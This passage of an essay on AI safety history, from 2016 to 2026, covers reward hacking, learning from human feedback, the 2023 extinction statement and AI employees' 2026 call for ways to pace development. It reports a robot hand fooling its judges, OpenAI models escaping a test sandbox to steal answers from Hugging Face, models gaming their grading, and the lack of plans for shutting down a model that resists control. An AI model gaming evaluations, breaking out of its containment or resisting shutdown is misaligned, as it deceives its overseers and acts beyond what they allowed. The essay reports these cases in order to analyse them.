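| Reward hacking | It covers a mess instead of cleaning it, because it earns its reward for seeing no mess |
| Oversight | It needs a person's judgment too often for anyone to supply it |
| Unsafe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| New conditions | It uses methods learned in an office on a factory floor |

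Graduate students could test these problems on the systems of the day. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, calls the paper influential. The year the paper came out, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford worked out how to train some kinds of systems so that they would not learn to avoid being interrupted.

The most useful result came in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how a machine could learn a goal that nobody had written down. It works like this:

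1. The system tries something, and a person watches two short clips of its behavior.
2. The person picks the better clip.
3. A second network learns to give each clip a score that predicts the person's choices.
4. The system practices getting higher scores, and the cycle repeats.

If the second network gives the clips scores a and b, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability:

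e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that the person chooses either option, and scores of 2 and 1 mean about a 73 percent chance that they choose the higher-scoring one. When the person's choices disagree with the predictions, training adjusts the network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been much harder.

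In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger, and OpenAI used a similar process for ChatGPT. Work that began partly out of worry about advanced AI became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. It also helped make chatbots popular, which probably sped up the race to build advanced AI. Without this work, someone else might have invented the method a year or two later.

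The main weakness of training AI with human feedback showed up immediately. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to move between the ball and the camera, because the human judges rewarded it when it appeared to be holding the ball.

Participants at a second meeting, in January 2017, also adopted 23 general principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of those present. The meeting was held at Asilomar, chosen in imitation of the biologists. The principles included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI that improves itself. California's legislature endorsed them the next year. No funder enforced the principles, so, unlike under the biologists' rules, nobody could lose a grant for ignoring them.

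### After the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio, who had changed their minds that spring, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

Governments took several steps over the following year. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain set up a public institute to test leading models, and the United States followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to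 define which risks would be intolerable and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough.

It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused. ChatGPT had already drawn politicians' attention to AI, and several of these measures were being planned before anyone signed. The statement probably made it easier for officials to mention extinction without sounding foolish, which was the kind of social permission Yudkowsky thought people lacked.

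Much of the political interest did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions", even though he thought the real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. The British institute survived under a new name, which suggests that an organization with staff and a budget can outlast the political interest that created it.

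### What was missing in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatures later rose to 1,386. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need "the option to buy time". But each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

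A letter from AI staff asked for political help with pacing AI, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories included Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had helped define the technical problems ten years earlier.

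Suppose three companies agree to pace their work by not training models above some level of ability for six months. They need a measure of ability that all three accept, a way to inspect each other's data centers without exposing trade secrets, and someone with the authority to say when the pause begins and ends. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that companies wanted a neutral body, backed by governments, that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Joliot's team had refused to keep quiet in 1939 for much the same reason, since they did not trust the others to keep quiet.

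OpenAI had just disclosed an example of what the employees feared. Two of its models, while taking a test of hacking ability, had escaped from the test's closed system and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. This is reward hacking, the second problem on the 2016 list, on a much larger scale than in the cleaning robot example. Researchers still had not solved the problem ten years after identifying it.

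The breach also tested OpenAI's pledge to pause development if a model reached the highest level of danger in its own safety policy, and to resume only once it had built better controls. Some outside experts thought these models might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it when Nolan wrote. A threshold agreed in advance is less useful if the company that would have to pause also decides whether the threshold has been reached.

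The US government could already block models, which is more power than the signatories' letter might suggest. According to Nolan, it had restricted some of the newest ones that summer with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay part of a release. But the government had no settled procedure for using this power and no equivalent power over Chinese companies.

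### From September to November

The warnings became blunter in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon left Anthropic two days later, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

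Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied for the government: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". His argument is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against the July request, which was for tools that would let rivals slow down together. Someone still has to persuade China, and an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

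Critics doubted the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger. The complaint was fair about Coxon's post but less fair about the July letter, which did make a request. The companies had few more detailed answers either. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a finding by Guidelight AI Standards, which studies safety practices, that few leading labs have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists control.

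Several of these questions had been on researchers' lists by 2017:

| Question | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| How can people teach a machine what they want? | Companies have methods that work for most everyday requests, but no plan they trust for superintelligence |
| How can companies avoid a race that makes them careless? | Many of their own employees say they are in one and cannot leave it alone |
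| What controls should apply to AI that improves AI? | AI is doing more of the research, and no international rules limit it |
| How would people stop a system that resisted? | Few labs have published a plan |

Christiano's position changed as well. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worried, among other things, that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. He had known about a small version of this problem for nine years, since he led the 2017 work in which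 the robot hand fooled its judges.

People outside the industry were pessimistic about the response. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts to imagine the world of 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 percent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5 percent thought national regulators and courts would keep up. The experts' field is foreign policy, so they are better judges of governments than of AI. They were also split almost evenly on whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI by then. Inspections would be much easier if there were only a few.

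More than 70 percent of those asked thought a serious accident was most likely to trigger change. Something similar happened in 1940, when editors accepted censorship as France was falling. An accident would make people willing to act but leave them little time to decide what to do.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year is very little time to reach an agreement with inspections. It is a more realistic deadline for a statement of principles, but countries already had several such statements.

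### Too late, too narrow or only talk?

A late start to discussion does not explain the missing tools well. If an inspection system takes eight years to negotiate, talks that began in 2017 would have finished in 2025. Governments were unlikely to open such talks in 2017, when the best AI was still playing board games. But a few dozen engineers and arms control specialists could have studied how to inspect a data center without any government commitment, and some of that work would be usable now.

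A better explanation is that the discussion was too narrow. The most developed results of 2014–2017 were technical, partly because computer scientists did most of the work and partly because technical problems make better research papers. The participants discussed racing, but mostly just agreed that it was bad. Saying that companies should cooperate on safety leaves open how they would do it, including who would inspect whom and what would happen to a company that cheated.

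The other reading is that more discussion would have changed little, because talk leads to action only when someone has the power and the motive to act. There is good evidence for this too, since executives signed the 2023 statement and kept building AI. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report on the atomic scientists. The report's strongest claim is that only people who make the decisions can reliably affect them. Langosco accepts a weaker version, that outsiders who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with. Szilard's experience supports that version, since he influenced his fellow physicists but failed to prevent the use of the bomb.

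Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies conditions that make private actors more likely to restrain themselves: an obvious risk, a small field, support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals, and a government that seems ready to step in. The study found only six cases somewhat similar to AI. Respected scientists are now warning about AI's risks, and few companies can train the most capable models. It is doubtful that the government condition is met, because the Trump administration has blocked particular models but opposes a general slowdown.

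The record on AI suggests that both readings are partly right. Companies quickly adopted ideas that each could benefit from on its own, such as learning from human preferences, but not ideas that helped only if rivals adopted them too, such as slowing down. More discussion would not have removed the companies' reasons to race, but it could have produced a detailed plan for when they wanted a way out. By July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees wanted one.

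Such a plan can matter even after years of being ignored. When Breit wrote to the editors in 1940, he could offer a scheme much like the one Szilard and his friends had drawn up, including a way for authors to keep the credit for papers they could not yet publish. This answered one of the objections that had helped defeat the pact a year earlier. Nobody has yet worked out an equivalent for an AI company that agreed to wait.
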